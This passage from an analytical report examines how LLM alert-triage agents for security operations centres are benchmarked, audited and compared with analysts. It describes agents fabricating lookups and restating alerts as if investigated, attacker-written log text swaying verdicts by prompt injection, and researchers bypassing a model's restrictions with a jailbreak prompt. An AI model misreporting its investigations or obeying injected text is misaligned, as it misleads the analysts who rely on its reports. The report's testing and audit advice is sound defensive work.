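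In one example from the paper, a mail account logged in successfully seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposed, with 0.95 confidence, that this was an attack because the logins looked too regular for a person. The Adversary replied that the ledger held no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program produces this pattern when it reconnects. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

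AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated 12 harmless ones. Its escalation load was 18.4%, close to the minimum of 18.0%, which is the share of alerts that came from attacks. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it always found at least one record before reaching a verdict on an attack alert.

Each alert took 12.7 seconds to process and cost about 11 cents. The invented team's 2,000 daily alerts would cost about $218 a day and take about seven hours if the system processed them one at a time.

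### Which part of AIDA helped

The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, all of which would have escalated harmless alerts. This cut needless escalations from 43 to 12 but didn't catch any attacks the Strategist had missed. With GPT-4.1, every AIDA investigation ended in the first round.

The researchers then removed roles and ran each version on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from attacks.

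| Roles in use | Attacks missed, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Only the version without a Judge was significantly worse than the full system overall. The other differences amount to a few alerts and could be due to chance.

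If one agent does almost as well as the whole system, the division of labour can't explain most of the improvement over Direct-Prompt. The Strategist's written instructions are a more likely cause. They tell the agent that a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation, that it should try other terms when a search returns little, and that an alert's content, such as the name of an attack tool, can be reason enough to escalate. The paper prints AIDA's instructions but not those of the five other approaches, so readers can't tell whether the other approaches included the same advice. The researchers also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four-day scenario. A fairer comparison would give Direct-Prompt the Strategist's instructions, and a team could try that with little work before building a system with four roles.

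The error rates also depend heavily on the underlying model. On the same 300 alerts, the full system made the same number of errors of each kind with GPT-4.1 as with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. With Gemma4 31B, it missed no attacks but escalated 31 harmless alerts, and with the older Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only five of the 54 attacks. A team that changes its model should therefore repeat the whole test, even if the instructions and tools stay the same.

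### A two-rule filter does better

If errors are independent, seven misses in 225 give a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 6.3% for the true miss rate. They probably aren't independent, because 220 of the attack alerts came from two kinds of activity: guessing directory names on a web server, and scanning the publishing software WordPress for weaknesses. AIDA's misses are also very unevenly spread.

| Attack activity | Alerts | Missed by AIDA |
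|---|---|---|
| Guessing web directories | 126 | 2 |
| Scanning WordPress | 94 | 1 |
| Scanning for network services | 3 | 3 |
| Gaining higher privileges on a machine | 2 | 1 |

AIDA missed 1.4% of the web-scanning alerts and four of the other five. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, and the overall miss rate of 3.1% reflects almost entirely how AIDA handled web scans. Many centres would classify scans as failed attacks and block them automatically, as the invented team does. The test had only two alerts from intruders who had already got in, which are the alerts the team most needs a person to see.

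Web scans were also easy to pick out in this data. In the paper's breakdown by detection rule, two rules produced only attack alerts and no harmless ones. The rule for requests a web server rejects as faulty produced 187, and the rule for repeated faulty requests from one source produced 33. A filter that escalated everything from these two rules and closed everything else would have done better than every agent in the study.

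| Method | Attacks missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 |
| Two-rule filter | 5 | 0 |

This comparison favours the filter, because choosing its rules required knowing the answers. On a public website, broken links and faulty programs also cause rejected requests, so the filter would probably escalate many harmless alerts there. It would also miss every attack that set off only other rules. But a good score on a test that two rules can nearly solve is weak evidence that an agent investigates well. Sorting by rule therefore belongs among the simple baselines a team runs first.

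The second scenario had a wider range of attacks, including the upload of a hidden control program to a web server, password cracking and data theft. AIDA ran with unchanged instructions on 337 alerts, missed one of the 20 from attacks and escalated two harmless ones. One miss in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The missed alert concerned a web address that appeared only once during a scan. The Strategist searched for that exact address and found only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge agreed to close the alert.

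AIDA's precision, the share of its escalations that were real attacks, was 95% in the main test, where 18% of alerts came from attacks. At the invented team's base rate of 0.5%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 29%, so roughly ten of its 33 escalations a day would be real. The team can review 100 a day, so this would still be an excellent result if it held for the team's own alerts. That is uncertain, because 96% of the harmless alerts in the main test came from three rules, one of them for ordinary mail logins.

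### How other tests compare

Agents can also err by flagging harmless activity. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models blocks of detailed system logs to read, so the models didn't need to search. On the alert-triage task in the larger of two datasets, every model caught all five attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless blocks and GPT-5 flagged 12. The models often treated unusual file names and bursts of activity as hostile.

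The scoring also makes detection look easier than it was. A model earned credit for detecting an attack if it flagged any block from that scenario, even a harmless one. GPT-5 flagged about 8% of harmless blocks, and harmless scenarios averaged about 15 blocks each. If those errors were independent, roughly seven in ten harmless scenarios would contain at least one false alarm.

The two studies may have found opposite errors because their models received evidence differently. An agent that has to search for evidence often finds nothing and closes the alert, while a model that receives thousands of log lines nearly always finds something odd in them. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models, instructions and data. But a team can't assume that an agent will keep making the same kind of error after a change in how it receives evidence.

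The tests also differ in the tasks they set. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, a test that gives each agent an alert and a file of captured network traffic. It measures how well an agent analyses evidence it already has, but not whether it can find that evidence. In another part, made up of detailed questions about known attacks, the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered every question correctly in only eight of 25 scenarios. Common causes of failure among the 11 models included faulty commands, shallow investigation and invented answers.

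*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent at Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cloud incidents. The test was meant to detect what the paper calls alert parroting, where an agent restates the alert as if it had investigated. A finding counts as new only if it was absent from the alert, required a search, and is independent evidence about what happened.

Both tests report errors in each direction, so their results can be applied to the invented team's 1,990 harmless alerts a day.

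| Agent and test | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Needless escalations a day for the invented team |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA on ALERT-BENCH | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 | 23 |
| GPT-5 on SIABench | 3 of 55 | 0 of 80 | 0, but up to 73 is plausible |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet on SIABench | 1 of 55 | 7 of 80 | 174 |
| Amazon's agent on SIR-Bench | 14 of 475 | 85 of 319 | 530 |

The rows aren't a ranking of the agents, because the alerts differ in difficulty, but they show how much a small difference on harmless alerts matters. Amazon's agent dismissed 73.4% of harmless cases, which is within the range that Begimher and colleagues give for experienced analysts. At that rate, it would still send the hypothetical team five times as many alerts as the team can review.

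SIR-Bench's overall figures for depth of investigation are unreliable. The paper reports that the agent made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attack cases, but no category exceeds 61.2%. The average across categories, weighted by size, is about 45%.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses investigations from working security centres, which are more realistic than simulated ones. Specialised agents gather evidence, and the system escalates an alert if any one line of inquiry gives cause. Compared with a single agent using the same tools, the system raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78. F1 combines precision with the share of real cases caught, and 1 is perfect. The median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds.

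The paper gives no separate miss rate. It reports that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but defines this as a rate among alerts the system judged not to need action. Taken literally, that is the share of dismissals that were wrong. A team comparing its own assistant with CORTEX would need the underlying counts.

Two further tests involve no decision to dismiss or escalate an alert. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), agents answer questions about eight simulated attacks by querying 57 tables of logs, and earn partial credit for finding intermediate clues. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions about malware reports and threat intelligence. One of *CyberSOCEval*'s two scores gives credit only if a model selects all the correct options and no others, according to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025). *OrgForge-IT* (2026),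 a test on detecting malicious insiders, criticises the multiple-choice format because it doesn't require a model to extract evidence from raw logs.

ExCyTIn-Bench is still useful for judging how quickly results go out of date. GPT-4.1, the model behind the main ALERT-BENCH results, scored 0.338 out of 1, while the later GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. Across models, the score was closely correlated (0.86) with the share of queries that ran successfully, so better searching probably accounts for much of the progress. The miss rates of 40% to 70% come from an old model, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 may do much better. Tsegai and colleagues ran the newest models they tested, Qwen3.5 and Gemma4, only inside AIDA.

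### Grading the trace

Elastic grades models partly on the actions recorded in the trace of each investigation. It plants a simulated intrusion in a working copy of its own product and gives every model the same agent, tools and data. The 21 requests cover seven kinds of task, with three requests for each, and range from clear instructions to vague or slightly misleading ones. In one, an analyst reports "noise" on the infected machine and asks whether it is a false positive.

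The suspicious file in the scenario has the fingerprint of a harmless test file that antivirus products flag on purpose, so a lookup in VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products, always reports it as malicious. "Malicious" is therefore the correct answer, but a model that gives it without running the lookup has guessed. Judges score the answers and traces from 1 to 10 without seeing the models' names. They can give at most 6 to an answer that lacks the required tool calls, however plausible it is.

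The cap penalizes guessing, but an average score can hide a fabricated answer. Two answers worth 9 and one fabricated answer worth 6 average 8. A security team should count fabricated answers separately, because one invented result can lead to closing the alert for a real attack.

Elastic's scores also can't be used as a miss rate. The 21 requests all concern a single real intrusion, so a model that treats everything as hostile would rarely lose points. Elastic reports that the ranking of models changes from one kind of task to another, which is a good reason to test a model on triage before using it for that task.

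### Failure conditions for the investigation

A team can check an agent's investigation on every alert, whereas it rarely learns of a missed attack. The tests above suggest three conditions.

| Failure condition | What counts as a breach | When the team checks | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal without evidence | No search returned a relevant record other than the alert itself, and no written exception covers the activity | Every dismissal | The alert reopens and the agent searches more widely; if it still finds nothing, a person decides |
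| Unsupported claim | The closing note states a fact that no search result contains | Every dismissal | The alert reopens; after a second breach in 30 days, the agent can't close alerts of that type |
| Verdict swayed by outside text | Irrelevant text in a log field turns a correct escalation into a dismissal | Before first use, monthly, and after any change to the model, instructions or tools | The agent can't close alerts that rely on such fields until engineers fix the fault and repeat the test |

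**Dismissal without evidence.** Across the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts that agents dismissed without finding any record came from attacks, compared with 9% of those dismissed with at least one record. The original alert does not count as evidence under this condition, because AIDA's miss in the second scenario would otherwise have passed. The log must also distinguish searches that found nothing from searches that failed, as AIDA's Executor does.

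People can't review every alert that fails this condition. About a fifth of the dismissals in the five-approach study had no supporting records, and at that rate the invented team would have nearly 400 such alerts a day. So the agent searches again before involving a person, and a written exception, such as a note that backups run at 02:00, counts as evidence.

**Unsupported claims.** If the agent has to cite a search result for each claim, software can check many of the claims by confirming that each address, file fingerprint or count in the closing note appears in the cited result. This would catch an invented lookup, or a web address like the one an analyst in the university SOC could not trace to any tool's results.

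Claims that something did *not* happen are harder to check. Verifying "no failed logins" requires a search that ran successfully, covered the right account and period, and would have returned any failed logins. Checking claims against their sources can't replace staged attacks, because an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a claim that matches its source.

Attackers can write some of the text an agent reads, because logs record the web addresses they request, the user names they try and the names of files they send. A language model may treat such text as an instruction or as evidence that the activity is harmless, a weakness called prompt injection. Wei and colleagues list it as a limitation of their system, and Begimher and colleagues leave testing for it to future work. ALERT-BENCH doesn't test for it either, although Tsegai and colleagues warn that tampered evidence could lead AIDA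 to a wrong decision. AIDA's separate roles may offer little protection, because the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge all read the same retrieved records.

To test for this, a team can take staged attack alerts that the agent escalates and add text to a field that outsiders can write to, leaving all other evidence unchanged. The verdict should stay the same. Models sometimes give different answers to identical inputs, so the team should also rerun the unaltered alerts and count a breach only if the added text changes the verdict repeatedly. One repeatable case counts as a breach, because an attacker who finds it can reuse it. Passing the test shows only that the agent resisted the texts the team tried. The team can also require every dismissal to rest on at least one record that outsiders can't write, such as an entry in the change calendar.

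Some investigations end without a verdict. Jajodia and colleagues found that GPT-5 stopped with policy-violation errors on some tasks, which they completed only by using a prompt designed to get around the model's restrictions. Elastic counts errors and timeouts separately from quality. This is sensible for comparing models, but in live use an alert without a verdict should stay open and count towards the escalation load.

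When an agent repeatedly fails the evidence condition on one type of alert, the cause may be missing logs. In SIR-Bench, the agent correctly identified 96% of attacks that involved running a malicious file, but made only 18% of the new findings that the engineers expected. Its logs recorded activity in the cloud account but not inside the machines, so changing the agent's instructions would not have supplied the missing evidence.

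## Records from deployed triage systems

Unlike researchers in a controlled test, companies that run triage systems on live alerts usually don't know which alerts came from attacks, so they compare the system's output with analysts' verdicts, experts' opinions or what analysts click on. Their published percentages therefore measure different things, and few are miss rates.

### Recommendations for 41% of incidents

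Microsoft launched Guided Response in April 2024. It used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to grade incidents as true positives, false positives or benign positives, and showed the grades to the customer's analysts. Freitas and Gharib summarise its triage results as 87% precision and 41% recall, but the 41% is the share of live incidents that received any recommendation. The 87% comes from an offline comparison with grades that customers' analysts had already assigned, where recall was 86%.

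The live system gives each grade a confidence score and shows only grades that clear a threshold meant to keep 90% of those shown correct. If it works as intended, analysts see about 369 correct grades and 41 wrong ones for every 1,000 incidents, and no grade for the other 590.

Analysts still have to handle the 590 incidents where Guided Response withholds a weak guess. They also have to check the other 410, because the system recommends a grade but doesn't close incidents. If a recommendation halved the time an incident takes, total work would fall by about 20%. The real saving would probably be smaller, since the incidents without a recommendation are likely to be harder.

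A precision target also gives little protection when attacks are rare, because an assistant that graded all of the hypothetical team's alerts as harmless would easily exceed a 90% target.

Freitas and Gharib say the most serious error, grading a true positive as harmless, is rare. In one region's offline test, they put it at 2.4%, or 220 of all 9,160 incidents. But only 1,149 of the 9,160 were true positives, so the model missed 19% of them. Some of these misses may be differences in terminology, because the model graded 170 of the 220 as benign positives, a category that customers define inconsistently. However, they didn't separate training and test incidents by date, which can make a model look better than it is.

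### Miss rates with unclear denominators

A similar confusion probably affects an older system for alerts from software on individual machines. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Filter*, group alerts by the command line that started the suspicious program. The system filters out an alert if it closely resembles a large group of earlier ones in every security-related feature, and it scores the remaining alerts by how unusual they are. The introduction puts the loss at 0.1% of malicious alerts or less, but the detailed results give different figures:

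| Alerts labelled by | Distinct attack alerts | Attack alerts removed, after adjustment | Harmless alerts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that writes the detection rules | 32 | 0 of 108 | 82.5% |
| The team that triages customers' alerts | 88 | 58 of 1,003 | 84% |

The adjustment duplicated alerts to match how often each kind occurs in practice. The miss rate in the second row is about 6%. The 0.1% is close to the share of removed alerts that were malicious (58 of 68,381), which is different from the miss rate. The perfect result in the first row is weak evidence, because no misses among 32 attack alerts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 9%.

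The most informative record from live use comes from Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that learns from what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month. Alerts count as similar if they report the same kind of behaviour or involve the same machine, account or other item at the same customer. AACT estimates the probability that an analyst would open an investigation, and closes the alert if that probability is below a threshold.

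Over six months and about 3.1 million alerts, AACT cut the number of alerts that analysts saw by 61%. This reduction came after Sophos had removed duplicates and applied filtering rules.

Turcotte and colleagues report a miss rate of 1.36%, where a miss is an alert that AACT would have closed but an analyst thought worth investigating. To find misses, Sophos held back a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed and sent them to analysts. It sampled each category of alert equally, so rare categories were heavily overrepresented.

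The paper doesn't state what the 1.36% is a share of. If it is a share of closures, AACT wrongly closed about 26,000 alerts in six months. If it is a share of the alerts that deserved investigation, the number is closer to 6,000, assuming that these were 13% of all alerts, the share that analysts investigated in the full six-month dataset. Turcotte and colleagues add that each customer had fewer than one wrong closure a week, but without the number of customers, this doesn't show which total is right.

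A sample that takes the same number of alerts from each category also needs to be weighted by category size before it gives an overall error rate. Suppose AACT closes 10,000 alerts of a common type and 100 of a rare type, and analysts check 50 of each. They find no misses among the common alerts and five among the rare ones, a raw rate of 5%. But five misses in 50 suggests only about ten among all 100 rare alerts, so the estimated share of wrong closures overall is about 0.1%. The paper doesn't mention this weighting.

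Turcotte and colleagues also found that, in all but two cases, the security event behind a missed alert had raised other alerts that AACT passed on. Both exceptions were discovered later and traced to analysts who had wrongly labelled similar alerts. The count can't include an attack if AACT closed its alerts and nobody sampled them or reported the attack afterwards.

### What analysts open first

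Freitas and colleagues tested Microsoft's newer incident-ranking system by asking security researchers to review the full queues of 1,000 customers and pick the incidents that deserved attention first. The researchers couldn't see how any method had ranked the incidents. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten matched the researchers' choices, compared with 52.1% when incidents were sorted by severity and 9.5% when they were in random order.

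This is good evidence that the ranking reflects expert judgement. But the experts judged urgency from the information available, and nobody compared their choices with which incidents later proved to be attacks. Much of the improvement also came from weights that Microsoft's security researchers had set by hand, without which the score was 79.3%. The result therefore partly shows that security researchers agree with one another.

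After launch, Freitas and colleagues compared the new system's ten highest-ranked incidents for each customer and day with the ten that would have ranked highest by severity. Analysts opened the alert details of 5.8% more incidents in the first group than in the second. The two lists shared about 80% of their incidents, and most of the difference in how often analysts opened the details came from the remaining 20%.

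The 5.8% measures attention, not attacks caught. It also doesn't show that the ranking caused the extra attention, because analysts saw the new order and people tend to open whatever is at the top. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge this. A company could separate the two effects by showing the severity order on randomly chosen days. To learn whether analysts caught more attacks, it would also have to count confirmed attacks and measure the time taken to find them.

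Users kept the default order in 97.4% of sessions, which may mean that they liked it or that they rarely change defaults. In a survey of 17 customers, ten said the scores reflected priority and six said they partly did.

### Agreement with analysts

Most other published figures compare an assistant's verdicts with analysts' verdicts. CrowdStrike (2025), a security company, reported that its Charlotte AI agreed with its own expert triage team's decisions more than 98% of the time, and took this to demonstrate accuracy. The company's data sheet, *Charlotte AI*, gives the same figure as "over 98% accuracy" and defines accuracy in a footnote as matching that team's decisions. CrowdStrike developed the triage feature with the same team and trained it on millions of real triage decisions.

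Google uses a similar measure. In *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*, Google employee WendyWillner (2025) calls it "verdict alignment" with human analysts but gives no rate. Google's agent labels an alert a false positive when there isn't substantial evidence to justify further review. Under that definition, the label can be correct even when the alert came from a real attack that left few traces.

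When attacks are rare, agreement with analysts, like accuracy, can be higher for an assistant that misses more attacks. If the hypothetical team's analysts judged every alert perfectly, an assistant that dismissed six of the ten daily attack alerts and made no other mistakes would agree with them 99.7% of the time. The team's current assistant, which misses far fewer attacks, would agree only 96% of the time.

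The security company Stellar Cyber reported 99.7% agreement with analysts after 124 days of customer trials, according to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026). Real threats were much more common in those trials. The software closed 8,047 alerts as confident false positives, 64% of its verdicts, and escalated 1,875 as real threats. This implies about 12,600 verdicts, including about 38 that analysts disagreed with. Even if all 38 were threats that the software had closed, it would have missed only about 2% of the threats that analysts recognised. The company evaluated 138,475 alerts in total, so this estimate assumes that the 99.7% applies to those 12,600 verdicts.

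The same counts weaken the workload claim. The company's announcement, in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026), gives the 64% as a share of all 138,475 alerts, which would be about 88,600 closures. The other article reports 8,047 closures, or 5.8% of the alerts.

Agreement with analysts is also a poor measure of accuracy when the AI's verdicts aren't independent of theirs. Elastic reports that in its own security centre, the share of AI verdicts that matched analysts' closing reasons rose from 60% to 92% after it kept the same model but gave its agents more background, including how analysts had closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days. Elastic instructs the agents to treat those closures as the truth. In an example from Elastic, a rule has fired 50 times and 48 of the alerts were false positives. An agent that always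 answered "false positive" would match the analysts 96% of the time but get both of the important alerts wrong.

Analysts at Elastic can close a case by clicking a single button labelled "AI Correct", which fills in the closing notes. Each click adds to the record of past closures that the agents read. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict, the agents will later find what looks like human support for it.

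The added background was still useful. When 40% of the verdicts were wrong, analysts stopped reading the summaries because checking them took longer than doing the triage themselves. Agreement with analysts can show whether an assistant follows local practice, which matters for benign triggers. Chen and colleagues use analysts' decisions to update the instructions for their alert agent at the Chinese technology company Baidu, because the company's priorities and tolerance for risk keep changing. But an assistant that copies local practice will also repeat the analysts' oversights.

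A more useful figure would be the share of analyst-escalated alerts that the assistant would have dismissed, counting only alerts that analysts judged before seeing its answer. None of these companies publishes it.

Published time savings also need careful reading. CrowdStrike's figure of more than 40 hours a week comes from multiplying the average number of alerts triaged by an estimated five minutes each, not from timing analysts. It corresponds to about 480 alerts a week. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) reports that Google's agent has investigated more than five million alerts and completes in 60 seconds an analysis that typically takes a person 30 minutes. An analyst who checks the result spends additional time, and the article gives no miss rate.

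### Why misses stay out of the records

Operators publish agreement rates partly because they can't calculate a miss rate from ordinary records, since dismissed alerts usually get no further review.

The invented team records an average of 9.5 confirmed attack alerts among its escalations and about 1,911 dismissals a day. These records would look the same whether the dismissals included an average of half an attack alert a day, for a miss rate of 5%, or five, for a miss rate of 34%.

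Reviewing a small random sample of dismissals would rarely find a missed attack. At a 5% miss rate, about one dismissal in 3,800 is a missed attack alert. A 2% audit would cover 38 dismissals a day and find about one miss every 100 days, even if reviewers recognised every attack. The team can spare time for only 11 reviews a day, less than a third of what this audit would require.

The estimate would also be very rough. If the audit found one miss in 100 days, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 23%. The audit would find no misses in 37% of 100-day periods, and the true rate could then still be as high as 14%. If the assistant missed five attack alerts a day, a random audit would find about one miss every ten days, so it can eventually reveal a collapse in performance. The team needs other methods to detect smaller changes.

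| Method | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Audit weighted towards risky types | The overall miss rate, with fewer reviews than a random audit | Misses in types that the team never samples |
| Planted test attacks | The miss rate for the attacks planted | The miss rate for the attacks that real intruders use |
| Double review | How often reviewers overlook attacks or disagree | Misses among alerts that nobody reviews |
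| Tracing back from confirmed incidents | Which alerts from known attacks the assistant dismissed | Misses in attacks that nobody discovered |

### Weighting the audit

Suppose the team suspects that most misses fall into a few types of alert, such as those from new rules or involving administrators' accounts. These types make up 100 of the 1,911 daily dismissals but 80% of the misses. The team uses eight of its 11 spare reviews on them and the other three on the other dismissals.

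| Per day | Risky types | All other types |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals | 100 | 1,811 |
| Missed attack alerts | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reviews | 8 | 3 |
| Misses that each finding represents | 12.5 | 604 |

With this audit, the team finds a miss about once a month, while 11 random reviews a day would find one about once a year. To estimate the total number of misses, the team multiplies each miss it finds by the number in the last row. A single miss among the other types would therefore account for most of the estimate for years, but the team still needs those three reviews because without them it would have no information about 95% of its dismissals.

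The gain depends on choosing the right types. The weighted audit would find misses no faster than a random one if they were spread evenly, and more slowly if they were concentrated in the other types. Sophos avoided guessing by representing each alert category equally. That works well for finding problems in rare categories but doesn't direct reviews to the most dangerous categories.

Audit reviewers should judge each alert without seeing the assistant's verdict. AACT normally shows analysts a threat score and the main reasons for it, but the paper doesn't state whether Sophos hid these for audited alerts.

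### Planting attacks

Planted attacks produce results quickly because the team knows the right answer and can choose how many to run, but the results depend on where the team plants them. Ramsey and Chakravarty describe a test in which a Google agent simulated the logs of a known attack that had spread through a compromised software package. Google ran the logs against its active detection rules, which flagged the middle stages but missed the initial entry and the final outgoing connection.

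That test measured the detectors, not triage. A team that plants activity in its logs should therefore record separately whether an alert appeared and whether the assistant escalated it. Planting finished alerts instead tests triage alone.

Planted attacks also have to look real to the assistant. Microsoft's ranking system gives less weight to known test and sample activity, so an exercise with recognisable test names might rank lower than a real attack would. If analysts close every planted alert as "harmless, exercise", systems that learn from past closures, like AACT or Elastic's agents, may learn to dismiss similar alerts from real intruders. The team should mark exercises in a separate field and keep them out of the history that the assistant reads.

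### Reviewing twice

In a double review, two analysts judge the same alerts without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they both examine 300 of the invented team's escalations over a month, which would use nearly all its spare reviews. One analyst recognises 28 attack alerts and the other recognises 24, including 21 that the first also recognised. If their mistakes are independent, the estimated total is 28 × 24 / 21 = 32. Together they found 31, so there is probably one attack alert that neither recognised.

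Double review of escalated alerts measures the analysts' errors, which a triage assistant's own miss rate leaves out. The estimate will be too low if both analysts overlook the same kinds of attack, as colleagues with the same training may well do. Double review of dismissals is less practical because it halves the number the team can check, and misses are already hard to find. A second opinion makes more sense for the few audited dismissals that look suspicious.

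Teams should also keep the alerts on which reviewers disagree. Several analysts reviewed each alert in one of the two sets in *Carbon Filter*, and Oliver and colleagues removed those with conflicting labels. Removing them makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier, because the ambiguous alerts are gone. Another reviewer could settle the conflicts, or the team could report the miss rate twice, once with the disputed alerts counted as threats and once with them counted as benign.

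### Tracing back from confirmed incidents

Once a team confirms an intrusion, it can collect every alert the intruder triggered and check what the assistant did with each. Of these methods, only this one uses real attacks whose full course is known. The team might find, for example, that the assistant dismissed the first three alerts and escalated the fourth a day later, a pattern it would miss by auditing single alerts.

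The sample is biased because many incidents come to light only when the assistant escalates something. In each of those incidents, the assistant had at least one success, so they can't be used to measure how often it misses an entire attack. To measure that, the team needs incidents it discovered another way, such as through a user's complaint or a warning from another organisation.

Such cases are rare. If the assistant had dismissed every alert in one of a team's ten independently discovered incidents that had raised alerts, the share of attacks missed entirely could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 45%. A single case can still reveal a fault that engineers can fix. Sophos traced both of its missed events to analysts' wrong labels, and Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to categories that several analysts have labelled.

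## Experiments on analysts working with automated advice

Even when the assistant escalates an attack, the analyst who opens the alert may mistake it for harmless activity. The invented team's assistant escalates 95% of attack alerts. If analysts recognise 90% of those, the team catches 85.5% of attacks and misses 14.5%, nearly three times the assistant's own miss rate. Suppose engineers improve the assistant until it escalates 99% of attacks, but analysts come to trust its summaries, check less and recognise only 86%. The team then catches 85.1%, but if it measured only the assistant, it would see the miss rate fall from 5% to 1% and count the change as a success.

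Objectives should therefore cover how well the analyst and the AI perform together. Records from live systems rarely show this, but experiments can measure it because researchers know which alerts are attacks and choose which analysts get advice.

### When the pair does worse than the machine

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data. Results varied so much that the averages predict little about any one task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, covered mostly older systems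 and found a similar shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pairs in that review did better than the better partner alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse when the AI was stronger.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, explain this with two quantities. Overlap, written λ here, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Trust, β, is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. Someone who ignores the overlap counts the shared clues twice. For such a person, a more capable AI can lower accuracy whenever

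λ > 1 − β/2,

which at full trust means that more than half of the AI's clues are shared. The loss from double counting alone is small. In this model, an analyst who is right 80% of the time drops to about 79% if the AI sees half of the same clues and nothing new.

Trusting the AI too little can do more harm than trusting it too much. Kong and colleagues fitted the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and GPT-4o alone was still more accurate than people working with it.

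A person and an AI working together can also outperform either one alone. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged emails with help from Llama 2, and 24 people with computer science training judged network events with help from GPT-4. None of the participants was a professional analyst.

| Task and measure | Model alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
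| Phishing: attacks caught | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing: flagged emails that were attacks | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Intrusion: attacks caught | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusion: flagged events that were attacks | 100% | 73% | 78% |

The pairs scored higher on both tasks on F1, which combines precision and recall. A team that cares mainly about misses would rate the model alone higher on the phishing task, because it missed nothing.

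The study used only six emails and four network events. The intrusion percentages correspond to 18 of 24 attacks caught together and 24 of 41 caught alone, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Participants in the intrusion task also always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

### Ignoring a system that cries wolf

An analyst who has seen hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a true one. Researchers call this under-reliance, or disuse. Security papers often support the idea with hospital research. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid and staff responded more slowly to true ones. From these studies, they argue that a submarine crew will stop believing its security display, but they ran no experiment of their own.

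*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes a web application built to test the cry wolf effect on security alerts. Participants see "impossible travel" alarms, such as logins from Miami and London 54 minutes apart, and choose whether to escalate each one. A playbook lists typical travel times and innocent explanations. For instance, the Miami login came from a mobile phone, and phones abroad often contact their home network first.

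In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) varied the share of false alarms. They recruited mainly through university computing groups and analysed data from 51 people, who each judged 50 alarms. One group saw 25 true alarms and the other saw seven. The researchers did not tell participants the false-alarm rate or give them feedback during the main task.

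| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden found no significant difference in the share of true alarms caught, reported workload, or frustration. The result on true alarms is weak evidence of no difference, because the second group had only seven true alarms, so each miss lowered a participant's catch rate by 14 percentage points. A real decline as large as the difference in means could have gone undetected.

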